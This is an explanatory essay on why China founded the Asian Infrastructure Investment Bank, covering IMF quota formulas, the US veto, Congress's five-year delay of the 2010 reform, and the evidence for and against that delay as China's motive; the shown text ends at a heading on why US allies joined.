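# The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank: why China founded it, why American allies joined, and what it suggests about rival AI institutions

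## How are votes shared out at the IMF, and why did the reform agreed in 2010 take until 2016?

The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB) is a development bank in Beijing that lends for roads, power grids, water systems and other infrastructure, mostly in Asia. China's president, Xi Jinping, proposed it in October 2013. It opened in January 2016 with $100 billion of capital, and China was by far its largest shareholder.

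Lenders of this type are called multilateral development banks. Many states jointly own such a bank, which borrows on the bond markets and lends the proceeds for development. The owners pay only a small part of their subscriptions in cash, known as paid-in capital. The rest, known as callable capital, is a pledge that the bank can draw on if it cannot otherwise repay its bondholders. The AIIB's capital is 20 percent paid-in and 80 percent callable, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB)*, a March 2017 briefing for the US Congress. China subscribed $29.7 billion, which on that split means about $5.9 billion in cash and $23.8 billion in pledges. Investors lend cheaply to a bank backed by such pledges, and the bank can pass the low rate on to governments that would pay more to borrow in their own name.

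When Xi made his proposal, China already belonged to three older institutions that the AIIB would resemble or work beside.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to governments that have run short of foreign currency, monitors its members' economies and gives them technical advice. It is not a development bank. Delegates from 44 countries designed it at a conference in Bretton Woods, New Hampshire, in 1944, and by 2015 it had 188 members.

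The same conference designed the World Bank, whose first job was to finance the rebuilding of Europe after the Second World War. It later turned to poorer countries. From the early 1980s, the World Bank and its regional counterparts shifted their focus from heavy infrastructure towards laws, institutions and economic policy, while campaign groups pressed them over the social and environmental harm done by big projects. The World Bank still put $11.7 billion into infrastructure in 2013, more than any other official lender, according to the Congressional Research Service.

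The Asian Development Bank (ADB) opened in Manila in 1966 and does similar work for Asia and the Pacific. Japan and the United States are its largest shareholders, with almost equal stakes.

The People's Republic took over China's seat at the IMF and the World Bank in 1980 and joined the ADB in 1986. It had its own director on the IMF's board, and Jin Liqun, who became the AIIB's first president, had earlier been a vice president of the ADB. China's "exclusion" from these institutions can therefore only mean that it had few votes for its size and no realistic claim to the top posts. By custom, a European runs the IMF, an American the World Bank and a Japanese the ADB.

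| | Share of world GDP, 2013 (%) | IMF votes before the 2010 reform (%) | World Bank votes, as agreed in 2010 (%) | ADB votes, around 2013 (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 22.4 | 16.7 | about 16 | just under 13 |
| Japan | 6.6 | 6.2 | about 7 | just under 13 |
| China | 12.7 | 3.8 | a little over 4 | about 5.5 |

The Congressional Research Service's April 2015 briefing, *IMF Reforms*, gives the GDP shares at market exchange rates, and the IMF's *Illustration of Proposed Quota and Voting Shares* (2010) gives the IMF votes. China's economy was almost twice the size of Japan's, but Japan had more votes in all three institutions. The gap between China's share of votes and its share of world GDP was widest at the IMF, where its voting share was less than a third of its GDP share. Japan's share of IMF votes roughly matched its share of world GDP.

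### From quotas to votes

Each IMF member is assigned a financial stake called a quota. The quota sets how much money the member must make available to the IMF, affects how much it can borrow, and gives it most of its votes. Quotas are counted in special drawing rights (SDRs), a unit whose value is based on a basket of major currencies. One SDR was worth about $1.38 in March 2015.

Every IMF member gets the same number of basic votes, plus one vote for each SDR 100,000 of its quota. Under a reform agreed in 2008, basic votes together make up 5.502 percent of all votes.

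China's 3.8 percent of the votes combined quota votes and basic votes. Once the 2008 reform was in place, China held 3.996 percent of all quotas. Quota votes made up 94.498 percent of the total, so its quota gave it 3.996 × 0.94498, or 3.776 percent of all votes. The other 5.502 percent were basic votes, split equally among 187 members, which gave China another 0.029 percent. The sum is 3.806 percent, as in the IMF's table. Basic votes added little to China's share but made up nearly all of Tuvalu's, which had 0.0008 percent of quotas and 0.0301 percent of votes.

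The important question is therefore who gets what quota. Since 2008 the IMF has had a single formula to guide the answer. It calculates what a member's share ought to be from four variables, each expressed as a share of the world total:

Calculated quota share = (0.50 × GDP + 0.30 × openness + 0.15 × variability + 0.05 × reserves)^0.95

GDP is a three-year average, weighted 60 percent at market exchange rates and 40 percent at purchasing power parity (PPP), which corrects for differences in price levels and makes poorer countries' economies look larger. Openness is the sum of what a country pays to and receives from the rest of the world in trade, income and transfers, averaged over five years. Variability measures how much a country's foreign receipts and capital flows swing around their trend, on the theory that a country with volatile flows is more likely to need the IMF. Reserves are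 official holdings of foreign currency, gold and similar assets. The exponent of 0.95 makes large members' shares a little smaller and small members' shares a little larger, and the IMF then rescales all the shares to add up to 100.

The IMF's *Fourteenth General Review of Quotas* (2010), which contains the data staff compiled for the 2010 talks, gives China's share of world GDP as 6.676 percent at market rates and 11.297 percent at PPP. China's blended share is therefore 0.6 × 6.676 + 0.4 × 11.297, or 8.52 percent.

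| Variable | China's share of the world total (%) | Weight | Contribution (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDP blend | 8.52 | 0.50 | 4.26 |
| Openness | 6.95 | 0.30 | 2.09 |
| Variability | 4.98 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| Reserves | 25.83 | 0.05 | 1.29 |
| Total before compression | | | 8.39 |

Compression and rescaling lower China's figure from 8.39 to 7.917 percent, and that of the United States from 18.73 to 16.99. China's actual quota share in June 2010 was 3.718 percent, due to rise to 3.996 percent when the 2008 reform took effect. It therefore had about half the share that the IMF's own formula gave it. Japan's actual share, 6.556 percent, was very close to its calculated share of 6.493. The countries with more than their calculated share were mostly smaller. Saudi Arabia held 2.930 percent against a calculated 1.337, and Belgium 1.932 against 1.324.

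IMF staff wrote in October 2010 that all the directors had misgivings about the quota formula and many thought it severely flawed, though they could not agree on what was wrong. The formula's openness variable helps small trading economies, especially in Europe. Belgium, for example, produced 0.8 percent of world GDP at market rates but accounted for 2.5 percent of world openness. China's share of GDP, the main variable, could range from 6.7 percent at market rates to 11.3 percent at purchasing power parity (PPP). But China's complaint did not depend on the choice of measure or weights, because its share of every variable was higher than its quota share of 3.996 percent. Any weighting of those variables would have given it a higher quota share before compression.

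The gap could get so wide because the formula only guides a negotiation. Quotas stay the same until members agree to change them, and the IMF's rules call for a review only once every five years. A review also need not change the shares. Members can raise all quotas in proportion to existing ones, which adds money but leaves the shares as they were. They can also distribute new quota according to the formula, or reserve some of it for a few countries that have fallen far behind. The last general increase before 2010 dated from 1998. In 2006 members agreed on a special increase for China, South Korea, Mexico and Turkey (IMF 2008). It raised China's share from just under 3 percent to about 3.7 percent, but China's economy was growing faster than that.

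### Why 16.7 percent is a veto

The IMF takes most of its everyday decisions, such as approving a loan, by a simple majority of the votes cast, and no member can block these decisions alone. Certain financial matters, such as the interest rate on IMF loans, need 70 percent of total voting power. Changes to how the institution works, such as amending its founding treaty or changing the number of seats on its board, need 85 percent.

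When a decision needs 85 percent of the votes, any member with more than 15 percent can block it. The United States held 16.727 percent, which left all the other members together with 83.273 percent, 1.7 points short of the threshold. The shares negotiated in 2010 reduce the US figure to 16.479 percent and raise the others' combined total to 83.521 percent, which is still below 85 percent.

No other single country comes near 15 percent, but groups of countries can reach it. Western Europe's four largest states, Germany, France, Britain and Italy, together held 17.5 percent, so they had a blocking minority whenever they agreed. Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa had 11.0 percent between them before the reform, and the 2010 package would lift them to 14.1 percent, a little under a percentage point short of a joint veto. I have found no evidence in the negotiating papers that anyone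 aimed for that result, but it shows the limits of what the emerging economies had won.

### What the members agreed in 2010

The United States did much to start the reform it later delayed. The IMF's founding treaty provides for a board of 20 directors, which the members had enlarged to 24 by special votes. Washington could therefore let four seats lapse. The Inter Press Service's *IMF Criticised for 'Fancy Footwork' over Real Reforms* (2010) describes how it used that power in August 2010 to push the Europeans, who held eight of the 24 seats outright, towards reform. In October, finance ministers and central bank governors of the G20, the group of major economies, struck the basic deal in Gyeongju, South Korea. Zhou Xiaochuan, governor of China's central bank, argued there for a larger Chinese quota and vote, and Beijing Review (2010) quotes him calling China "the biggest developing and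 low-quota country".

The IMF's executive board adopted the package on 5 November 2010. Member governments then voted through their governors, usually finance ministers or central bank heads, and those in favour held 95.32 percent of the voting power, according to the IMF (2010). The US governor must have voted in favour, since all the other members together held less than 84 percent.

The package doubled total quotas, from SDR 238.4 billion to SDR 476.8 billion, or about $756 billion at the time. It moved more than six percentage points of quota share to what the IMF calls dynamic emerging market and developing countries, and more than six points from over-represented to under-represented members. These shifts overlap, so they can't be added together. Emerging and developing countries as a whole gained only 2.8 points of quota share and 2.6 points of votes, according to the tables the IMF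 (2010) attached to its announcement, because many of the countries that lost share were also developing countries. Saudi Arabia's quota share fell from 2.93 to 2.10 percent, and Venezuela's from 1.12 to 0.78 percent.

China gained the most from the reform. Its quota share was to rise from 3.996 to 6.394 percent and its voting share from 3.806 to 6.071 percent, which would move it from sixth place to third. Its quota share would be slightly below Japan's 6.464 percent and about a fifth below the share given by the IMF's quota formula.

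Part of the shortfall seems to come from a cap. In October 2010 IMF staff circulated a compromise paper, also titled *Fourteenth General Review of Quotas* (2010), which suggested limiting how much any one country's quota could grow, to leave more for other emerging economies. One version set the limit at 220 percent and would have constrained only China, Luxembourg and Turkey. The final numbers fit that version closely. If total quotas double and China's share goes from 3.996 to 6.394 percent, its quota becomes 3.2 times as large, an increase of 220 percent. Turkey's increase is almost the same. The cap lowered China's share only a little, because without it the staff's method would have raised quotas by at most 240 percent, which for China would have meant a share of no more than about 6.8 percent.

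The package also required all directors on the board to be elected. Until then, the five members with the largest quotas had appointed their directors, while the other members elected theirs, alone or in groups. The advanced European countries also promised to give up two of their seats. This needed no treaty change, and they began to act on it in November 2012, when Belgium and the Netherlands merged their seats and several other groups agreed to rotate theirs with countries such as Turkey and Poland.

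The 2010 reform cut the United States' share of IMF votes by a quarter of a percentage point. Belgium, whose economy is a small fraction of the size of America's, gave up more than twice as much quota share as the United States did.

### Five years in Washington

The members set a deadline of October 2012 but missed it by more than three years. The way the governors had structured the package helps explain the delay.

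The 2010 reform combined an all-elected board with an increase in quotas. The board change required an amendment to the founding treaty, which three-fifths of the members, with 85 percent of the votes, had to accept. The quota increase needed only the consent of members with 70 percent of quotas, which the other members could reach without the United States. But the governors had decided that no quota could go up until the amendment came into force, so the US veto over the amendment also let it block the new money and the change in voting shares.

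The Congressional Research Service reports that by 4 March 2015, 163 members with 80.17 percent of quotas had consented to the quota increase. The amendment had been accepted by 146 members, well above the 113 required, but they held only 77.07 percent of the votes, and it needed 85 percent. US acceptance would take the total to almost 94 percent, and the amendment could not pass without it.

The American president could not agree to the reform alone. The US law governing IMF membership forbids the administration to agree to a change in the American quota, or to accept an amendment to the treaty, unless Congress authorises it by law. Congress probably had to appropriate money too. Until 2009 it had treated payments to the IMF as an exchange of one asset for another, with no budget cost. That year it began treating new commitments like loans that might not be repaid, and set aside $5 billion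 against about $108 billion of them, so voting for IMF funding now had a small but visible budget cost.

For the first few years, the Obama administration looked for a way to bring legislation forward without making a formal budget request. It first made a request in its fiscal year 2014 budget, which it sent to Congress in April 2013. Congress did not grant it, and the administration repeated the request for 2015 and 2016.

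The second attempt came in spring 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea. The Senate included the IMF legislation in its version of an aid bill for Ukraine. The pairing made some sense because Ukraine was turning to the IMF for help, and a member's quota affects how much it can borrow. The Senate removed the IMF provisions before the bill passed.

Other members were losing patience. The membership had meant to finish the next review of quotas by January 2014, and the IMF's *Press Release No. 14/22* (2014) records the board's report to governors that month on the state of the review and the 2010 reform. In October 2014 the members agreed to look at other options if the United States had not acted by the end of the year. Congress then passed its big spending bill for fiscal 2015, which included nothing for the IMF. The IMF's *Press Release No. 15/20* confirms that the quota review also missed its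 new deadline of January 2015.

Christine Lagarde, the IMF's managing director, asked her staff for ways to proceed without Congress. One option was to separate the quota increase from the amendment. But if every other member took up its new quota and the United States did not, the American quota share would fall from 17.7 percent to slightly under 10, and the United States would lose its veto. This option needed American consent, which the Congressional Research Service thought highly unlikely. The other option was a special quota increase for a few under-represented countries, which most experts at the time considered the more likely stopgap.

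### What the opponents said

Some of the opposition in Congress had to do with money and some with influence.

Opponents said the IMF already had enough money. Quotas supplied only about a quarter of its $1.28 trillion in resources. It could also draw on the New Arrangements to Borrow (NAB), a set of standing credit lines worth about $510 billion from 38 members, and on separate loans from individual governments. Some members of Congress objected in particular to using IMF funds in the eurozone debt crisis, because they thought Europe was rich enough to rescue itself. Bills introduced in both chambers during the 2011–2012 Congress would have taken back the commitments the United States made in 2009.

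Supporters replied that borrowed money was a poor substitute. Loans from governments can expire, and the IMF can use the NAB only after lenders with 85 percent of the commitments agree to activate it, and then for no more than six months at a time, which is awkward in a crisis. Supporters also pointed out that the reform would not raise the total American commitment, because the United States would take the same amount out of the NAB as it added to its quota. According to the Congressional Research Service's *IMF Quota and Governance Reforms*, the US quota would double to $115.2 billion while its NAB commitment fell from about $95.9 billion to $39.1 billion, taking the total from roughly $153.5 billion to $154.3 billion.

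A better version of the money argument concerned control. The United States could block the activation of the NAB but not an ordinary loan from quota resources, which needs only a simple majority of the board. The swap therefore moved around $57 billion from a fund over which Washington had a veto to one over which it had none. Supporters could reply that the United States had never lost money on its quota and even earned a little interest on it, but this only made the loss of control less worrying and did not disprove it.

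On influence, critics doubted that the emerging economies shared the norms of the existing institutions. They feared that governments that favoured state-led development might use their new votes to steer IMF policy away from what the advanced economies preferred. Supporters replied that the United States would keep its veto and that a fairer distribution of votes would make countries more willing to support the IMF. Douglas Rediker, a former American official at the IMF, argued in 2012 that Washington had championed the reform to earn goodwill by correcting an unfair structure.

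The vote shares favour the supporters' argument. After the reform, the advanced economies would still hold 55.3 percent of the votes, enough to win any vote decided by simple majority if they voted together. China would have 6 percent. A member of Congress could reasonably worry about the trend, but this reform did not give emerging economies control of the IMF's policies.

By refusing to act, Congress kept the NAB veto for a few more years and the American voting share a quarter of a point higher than under the reform. But the United States took the blame for holding up a reform that most of the membership had accepted. In April 2015, the Congressional Research Service warned Congress of a strong backlash if it refused for good.

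### Approval at last

Congress gave way in December 2015 and put the reform into the spending bill for fiscal 2016. The Congressional Research Service (2015) noted that the bill would fund the whole increase in the US quota. The bill went to President Obama on 18 December as part of a wider budget deal, according to Central Banking's *IMF reforms approved by US Congress*. As a concession to sceptics, American participation in the NAB would end in December 2022 unless Congress renewed it.

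Once the United States accepted the reform, the IMF could put it into force in late January 2016. The IMF described the changes in *Historic Reforms Double Quota Resources*. The 2008 reform had also been slow to ratify, taking almost three years, compared with just over five for the 2010 reform. In October 2010, while members were negotiating the second reform, the first still lacked enough acceptances.

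The world economy changed while the reform was delayed. On 2010 data, the formula gave emerging and developing countries 41.8 percent of quotas, and the reform package awarded them slightly more, 42.3 percent. By 2015, the IMF's updated calculation put their share at 48.7 percent. When the reform took effect in January 2016, the share it gave them was therefore more than six points below the formula's figure, a wider gap than the one the negotiators had set out to close.

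## Did the delay lead China to found the bank?

By 2015 many people in Washington believed that Congress had driven China to found the AIIB. The dates seemed to fit, because Xi Jinping proposed the bank a year after the IMF's members had missed the deadline for their reform, which the American veto was still blocking.

| Date | IMF reform | New institutions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2007 or 2009 | | Zheng Xinli, a Communist Party policy adviser, has the idea of a bank for Asian infrastructure |
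| November 2010 | The IMF's board adopts the reform | |
| October 2012 | Members miss their deadline | |
| April 2013 | The Obama administration first asks Congress for approval | |
| July 2013 | | Zheng writes a proposal for Xi |
| October 2013 | | Xi announces the plan in Indonesia |
| July 2014 | | Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa sign treaties for a development bank and a reserve arrangement |
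| October 2014 | Members agree to look at other options if the US does not act by the end of the year | 21 Asian states sign a memorandum to found the AIIB |
| December 2015 | Congress approves the reform | |
| January 2016 | The reform takes effect | The AIIB opens |

But the idea for the bank is older than the reform.

### Where the idea came from

Zheng Xinli was a senior figure in the policy research office of the party's Central Committee. In late 2007 he visited villages along the Mekong in Laos, where farmers had fertile land but no good way to get crops to market, according to a December 2015 New York Times report that the Kashmir Observer reprinted. He took a plan for a bank to aides of Hu Jintao, then China's president, but they were not interested. Zheng himself gives a later date. *AIIB 'father' tells of bank's birth* (Hua, 2015) reports that he told a Washington audience he began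 thinking about the bank in 2009. Both dates are before the IMF's members agreed on the 2010 reform, so Congress's failure to approve it can't have inspired his idea.

Zheng then moved to a think tank, the China Center for International Economic Exchanges. When Xi became president in March 2013, Zheng and his new colleagues saw a chance to revive the plan. Zheng wrote a proposal in July, and the centre's chairman, Zeng Peiyan, sent it to Xi and the premier, Li Keqiang, who both endorsed it. The proposal later appeared in a collection of Zheng's work as *Suggestions on Building an Asian Infrastructure Investment and Financing Institution* (Zheng 2018). Its abstract begins with the November 2012 party congress's call for more "connectivity" with China's neighbours, meaning transport, power and communications links.

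Xi announced the plan within three months. He raised it twice during his visit to Indonesia, on 2 and 3 October 2013, according to China Daily's *Xi in call for building of new 'maritime silk road'* (2013). In his speech to the Indonesian parliament, published in China Daily's *President Xi gives speech to Indonesia's parliament* (2013), he promised that the bank would give priority to Southeast Asian states' needs.

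Jin Liqun led the working group that prepared the bank from February 2014. By June, Chinese officials had toured Asia and the Middle East and found 22 interested countries, according to *China aims to break U.S. hold in Asia* (Smith, 2014), which cited the Financial Times. The planned capital was now $100 billion, double the original figure according to the New York Times.

On 24 October 2014, China and 20 other Asian states signed a memorandum in Beijing. They included India, Vietnam, the Philippines, Pakistan and Singapore, according to *U.S. Allies Split with Washington, Bank with China* (Snell, 2015), a briefing for a commission that advises Congress on China. Indonesia, where Xi had announced the bank, followed in November. The signatories chose Beijing as the headquarters and set authorised capital at $100 billion, with half subscribed at the start. Most were developing countries that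 could hope to borrow from the bank, and they had far less to gain from the extra votes the IMF reform would give China.

### The people who blamed Congress

On 17 March 2015, the day France, Germany and Italy applied to join the AIIB, US Treasury Secretary Jacob Lew appeared before a House committee to ask again for approval of the IMF reform. "It's not an accident that emerging economies are looking other places," he told the committee, as Lange and Miedema (2015) reported for Reuters. He attributed this to their frustration that the United States had stalled a mild and reasonable reform. In his written statement, *Testimony of Secretary Lew before the House Financial Services Committee*, he argued that the reform would help to keep emerging economies "anchored" in the existing system. Maxine Waters, the committee's senior Democrat, explicitly described the AIIB as part of the developing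 countries' response to the failure to ratify, according to the transcript published by the U.S. House of Representatives.

Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, took a similar view in Hong Kong that June. China Daily's *Bernanke faults US on the AIIB, sees yuan shoring up* (2015) reports him saying that Congress had only itself to blame, and that he understood why other countries might want to go their own way if it would not let the IMF's votes reflect changing economic weights. But at the same event he also called the AIIB a prestige project, according to FinanceAsia's *Bernanke dubs AIIB, renminbi push symbolic*. If China was looking for prestige, it might well have wanted its own bank even with a few more votes at the IMF.

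Lew and Waters were trying to win a vote in Congress. Close allies had also just ignored the administration's advice about the AIIB, and it suited the administration to blame Congress. Cai and Zhou, in *China-led Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank reflects mainland's rising power*, quote a member of Congress as saying that foot-dragging over the IMF had "created chance for China to assert itself". None of these speakers cited a Chinese document or decision that linked the IMF delay to the bank's founding. They were inferring China's motive, and although the inference was plausible, they had a reason to make it.

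Xu Hongcai, who ran economic studies at the think tank that had sent Zheng's proposal to Xi, comes closest to supporting them from the Chinese side. He complained to the New York Times that the United States had accepted the IMF reform when its economy was weak and gone back on its word once the economy improved. This is good evidence of resentment among people close to the project, but in the quoted remarks Xu does not claim that the delay led to the bank. Jin Liqun wrote in a book chapter that the United States risked losing its international relevance while "stuck in its domestic political quagmire". A Carnegie Endowment commentary (August 2014) went further and argued that the American veto had made every attempt to reform the IMF and the World Bank from within useless.

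Chinese officials usually gave other reasons. Zhu Guangyao, a vice minister of finance, told a Washington audience in April 2015 that the bank met a real demand for infrastructure and was partly a response to the World Bank's shift towards social development in the early 2000s. He also urged Congress to pass the IMF reform, but *Asian Bank not Intended to 'Overthrow' World Bank, says Chinese Official* (Sen, 2015) presents this as a separate request. Zheng based his proposal on Asia's need for infrastructure, China's large foreign reserves and its duty to help its neighbours, and did not mention IMF votes.

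Zhu and Zheng were both speaking in Washington and had reason to be tactful. The abstract of Zheng's published proposal is more openly ambitious, describing the AIIB as a step towards wider international use of China's currency, the renminbi, and towards reform of global governance, and as an achievement that raises China's international standing. The desire for more power was therefore part of the project, or at least of how Zheng later described it. But this doesn't show that the stalled vote in Congress led China to found the bank, because China could have wanted more power regardless of the vote.

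### The case against

In June 2015 Scott Morris answered Bernanke in the Center for Global Development's *When It Comes to the AIIB, US Focus Should Be the MDBs*. He argued that the IMF is not a development bank, and that China had led the creation of a bank to do what the World Bank and the ADB do, not to rival the IMF. In 2012 Congress had approved a World Bank governance reform that made China the bank's third-largest shareholder, and China was also one of its largest borrowers.

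Morris thought the complaint behind the AIIB was that the existing development banks had too little capital. China and other emerging economies had sought increases at the World Bank and the ADB for years. The shareholders agreed to increases in 2010, with American support, but these did not keep up with demand for infrastructure, and the United States opposed going further. On this account, Washington helped bring about the AIIB by keeping the development banks small. He wrote that the problem would remain even if Congress passed the IMF reform the next day.

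Lew's written testimony gives Morris some support. In it, Lew admits that the United States had fallen far enough behind on its promised payments to the development banks to raise "significant questions about U.S. credibility". Morris is less convincing when he plays down China's frustration with the World Bank. China ranked third there in voting power, but its share of the votes was still far smaller than its share of world GDP.

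James Roberts of the conservative Heritage Foundation, who opposed the IMF reform, denied any link between its delay and the bank's founding. He wrote in *Would China Have Launched the AIIB If Congress Had Approved IMF Reforms?* (2015) that China had long paid for infrastructure abroad to benefit its own elites. He thought a link was even less plausible because China might also want to expand its influence at the expense of America and Japan.

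That last step does not follow, because a government that wants influence and can't get it in one institution has more reason to look for it in another. Roberts may be right that China would have gone ahead anyway, but he offers little evidence about how Beijing decided. He also had as much interest in denying the link as Lew had in asserting it.

### Other reasons to want a bank

The case for more infrastructure lending was independent of events at the IMF. In 2009 the ADB estimated that Asia would need $8 trillion of infrastructure over the next decade to keep growth stable, but it expected to make only about $13 billion a year in new loans, according to Snell. Even if all of it had gone to infrastructure, that lending would have covered less than 2 percent of the roughly $800 billion needed each year. Adding the World Bank's worldwide infrastructure lending in 2013 would have raised the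 share to about 3 percent.

These figures make the gap look wider than it was, because governments and private investors pay for most infrastructure themselves. Estimates of need can also include projects that could not repay a loan, and Snell asks how many projects in Asia could. Robert Kahn, an economist at the Council on Foreign Relations, pointed to environmental, social and legal obstacles as well as money in *A Bank Too Far?*. He thought the AIIB came from both a wish to build infrastructure better and frustration with the older institutions, including over the stalled quota reform.

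Asia's need for infrastructure explains why China chose this kind of institution better than it explains when China founded it, because Asia needed roads and power stations just as much when Hu's aides turned Zheng down.

Zheng's second reason was China's large foreign reserves, which he thought China could put to better use. The plan in GlobalCapital's *China pushes 'Asian investment corporation' plan* rested on a similar argument, that Asia had large savings and large unmet needs but lacked good ways to connect them. The plan's Chinese sponsor would not say whether reserves might finance it. But the AIIB was a tiny outlet for reserves, since China's cash contribution was only about $5.9 billion.

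China may also have wanted to find work abroad for its builders, who had too little at home, but the evidence for this motive is circumstantial. During the October 2013 tour on which Xi announced the bank, he and Li Keqiang lobbied Southeast Asian governments to let Chinese companies take part in large infrastructure schemes, according to the Washington think tank CSIS. Indonesia alone had drawn up a $400 billion construction plan, China Daily reported. But China could already finance its contractors abroad through two state lenders, the China Development Bank and the Export-Import Bank of China. Their loans could favour Chinese firms more openly than loans from a bank with many owners. Erica Downs of the Brookings Institution, whom Snell quotes, saw a different advantage in a multilateral bank, which would look less threatening and could make China's economic expansion seem more legitimate.

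The bank also fitted a larger plan. In the same speech to Indonesia's parliament, Xi proposed the maritime half of what became the Belt and Road Initiative, a programme of railways, roads, pipelines and ports linking China with the rest of Asia, Europe and Africa. China announced a separate Silk Road Fund in November 2014 (Asian Century Institute, 2015). Jin Liqun said at Brookings (2015) that connectivity was the only way to link poor regions to economic opportunity, and that the idea came from China's own experience of development. Xi gave the same purpose in *Remarks by H.E. Xi Jinping* (2020). These are public statements by the bank's founders, but they agree with Zheng's proposal of July 2013, which he wrote for China's leaders rather than a foreign audience.

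China also had a complaint about its votes at the ADB, where it held less than half as many as Japan. Snell writes that China and other emerging economies tried and failed to rebalance the votes at the IMF, the World Bank and the ADB, often because the United States opposed the change or did nothing. She overstates the failure at the World Bank, where members agreed on a modest shift, and she gives no date or details of a Chinese request that other ADB members refused. The ADB complaint would explain the AIIB better than the IMF one, since the ADB and the AIIB do the same work in the same region, but the evidence for it is thin.

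### A reserve arrangement tied to the IMF

In July 2014 the BRICS countries (Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa) met in Fortaleza, Brazil, and founded two institutions, one of which resembles the IMF.

One was the New Development Bank, a lender for infrastructure and sustainable development based in Shanghai. India had proposed it in 2012, and the five leaders had agreed to go ahead in March 2013, half a year before Xi announced the AIIB. Each member subscribed $10 billion, $2 billion of it in cash, and got the same number of votes. Unlike the New Development Bank, the AIIB offered China a membership across Asia and a much larger share of the votes than any other member.

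The other was the Contingent Reserve Arrangement, through which the five states promise to lend each other dollars in a currency crisis. It came into force on 30 July 2015, according to *The Contingent Reserve Arrangement Treaty comes into force*, a notice from the Russian business association RSPP. Under the treaty text published by BRICS (2016), each central bank keeps its own reserves instead of paying into a common fund. When a member asks for help and the others agree, they sell it dollars for its own currency. The member later buys its currency back at the same exchange rate and pays interest on the dollars.

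Each member's borrowing limit is its commitment times a multiplier. It can borrow 30 percent of that limit with only the other members' consent. To borrow the remaining 70 percent, it must also have an IMF loan programme with policy conditions and be meeting those conditions.

| | Commitment ($bn) | Multiplier | Borrowing limit ($bn) | Available without an IMF programme ($bn) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
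| China | 41 | 0.5 | 20.5 | 6.15 |
| Brazil | 18 | 1 | 18 | 5.4 |
| Russia | 18 | 1 | 18 | 5.4 |
| India | 18 | 1 | 18 | 5.4 |
| South Africa | 5 | 2 | 10 | 3.0 |

To borrow even the 30 percent, a member must be meeting its duties to report data to the IMF and submit to its regular economic reviews. Loans without an IMF programme last six months, and members can renew them three times, for at most two years in total. With a programme, the maximum is three years. In *Is the BRICS Contingent Reserve Arrangement a Substitute for the IMF?*, Steil and Walker dismissed the sums available without a programme as "chicken feed" compared with what Russia and Brazil had borrowed from the IMF in past crises.

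China gained about 40 percent of the votes, because the five members share 5 percent equally and split the rest by commitment (1 + 0.95 × 41). The borrower has no vote on its own loan, so if Brazil asked for money, China would have just under half of the remaining votes and would need only one other lender for a majority. But changing the 30 percent share requires consensus, so China can't loosen the tie to the IMF by itself.

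If the delay in Congress pushed China towards any new institution, it was more likely the reserve arrangement, because that does a small part of the IMF's job. Morris overlooked the arrangement when he contrasted the AIIB with a rival to the IMF. Yet the arrangement's members made most of its money depend on IMF approval, which they would hardly have done if they had wanted to escape the IMF. In 2025 they still asked for a realignment of IMF quotas and put the IMF at the centre of the world's financial safety net, with the reserve arrangement as a complement (BRICS 2025).

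The difference in function weakens the case against Congress but does not refute it. A government that feels slighted at the IMF may respond wherever it has the best chance of success. China had plenty of money, long experience of building infrastructure, and many neighbours that wanted loans, so it could found a development bank much more easily than replace the IMF. On this view, though, the IMF delay was only one slight among several. The New York Times report mentions another: Obama had left China out of the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a planned trade agreement, and insisted that Beijing should not write the rules of trade.

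### After Congress gave way

Congress ended the delay by approving the reform on 18 December 2015. Xi still opened the bank on 16 January 2016, in front of representatives of 57 countries, according to the text of his speech in "The World and Japan" Database (2016). If China had built the AIIB only to protest the delay, it might have lost interest once the delay ended.

The bank's opening shows that the project no longer depended on the delay, but it doesn't show what Xi would have done in 2013 if Congress had approved the reform on time. By December 2015 China had recruited its members, negotiated a treaty and chosen a president, so stopping would have been humiliating, whatever the original motive.

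China's conduct before the vote is more informative. China wanted both more votes at the IMF and a bank of its own, and it pursued them at the same time. Li Keqiang urged the United States to approve the IMF reform as soon as possible when Lew visited Beijing in March 2015, according to China Daily's *US 'willing to work with AIIB'* (2015). By then the memorandum was five months old and European governments were applying to join. Zhu made the same request in Washington a few weeks later, and said of the IMF and the World Bank that "those agencies are also our agencies".

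### Necessary, faster, or easier to defend

The claim that the delay caused China to found the bank can mean three things: that there would have been no AIIB without the delay, that China would have founded it anyway but later, or that the delay made the bank easier to defend to other governments.

The evidence is mostly against the claim that the delay led China to found the bank. Zheng had the idea before the 2010 reform existed, and the reasons in his proposal would have applied even if Congress had approved the reform promptly. The reform was also too small to have satisfied China. It would have given China 6 percent of the votes in the IMF and a quota of about SDR 30.5 billion, or some $42 billion at the exchange rate of March 2015. In the AIIB, a subscription of $29.8 billion, most of it only pledged, bought 26 percent of the votes. No IMF reform under discussion would have given China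 nearly as much influence. Quick approval might still have persuaded Xi to be patient, but nothing Chinese officials have said publicly suggests it.

It is harder to tell whether the delay sped the project up. Hu's aides rejected the plan and Xi accepted it. The IMF reform was delayed in between, but the president also changed and the party adopted connectivity as a goal. The missed deadline, the party congress and Xi's arrival as president all fell within six months, so we can't use the timing to separate their effects. The delay was also not yet exceptional when Xi made his announcement. The 2010 reform was almost three years old, and the 2008 reform had taken about that long to ratify. The worst disappointments came in 2014, when the US Congress twice left the reform out of bills it passed. By then the plan was already under way, but the disappointments could have made Chinese officials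 more determined as they recruited members. Xu's remarks suggest that people around the project were angry.

The third claim has the best support, because it does not depend on knowing what Xi was thinking. The American treasury secretary, a former head of the Federal Reserve and a senior member of Congress all said publicly that emerging economies had a fair complaint. The Atlantic Council's *Exit, or Voice?* (2015) argued that a bank like the AIIB was foreseeable in 2010 because reform depended on Congress. This overlooks the bank's earlier origins, but it shows how readily people in Washington accepted the explanation. Lew conceded in April 2016, in *Treasury Secretary Jacob J. Lew Remarks at Council on Foreign Relations*, that the five-year wait had led many abroad to question America's leadership of the world economy. When his government told others that China should work through the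 existing institutions, they could reply that China had tried to, and that the United States was the member causing the delay.

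## Why did American allies join when Washington asked them not to?

The United States asked its allies to stay out of the AIIB, but most of the important ones joined anyway. The Congressional Research Service's list of founders includes 13 NATO members and four other American allies: Australia, South Korea, the Philippines and Thailand. Japan was the only large ally in Asia that did not join.

### The American campaign

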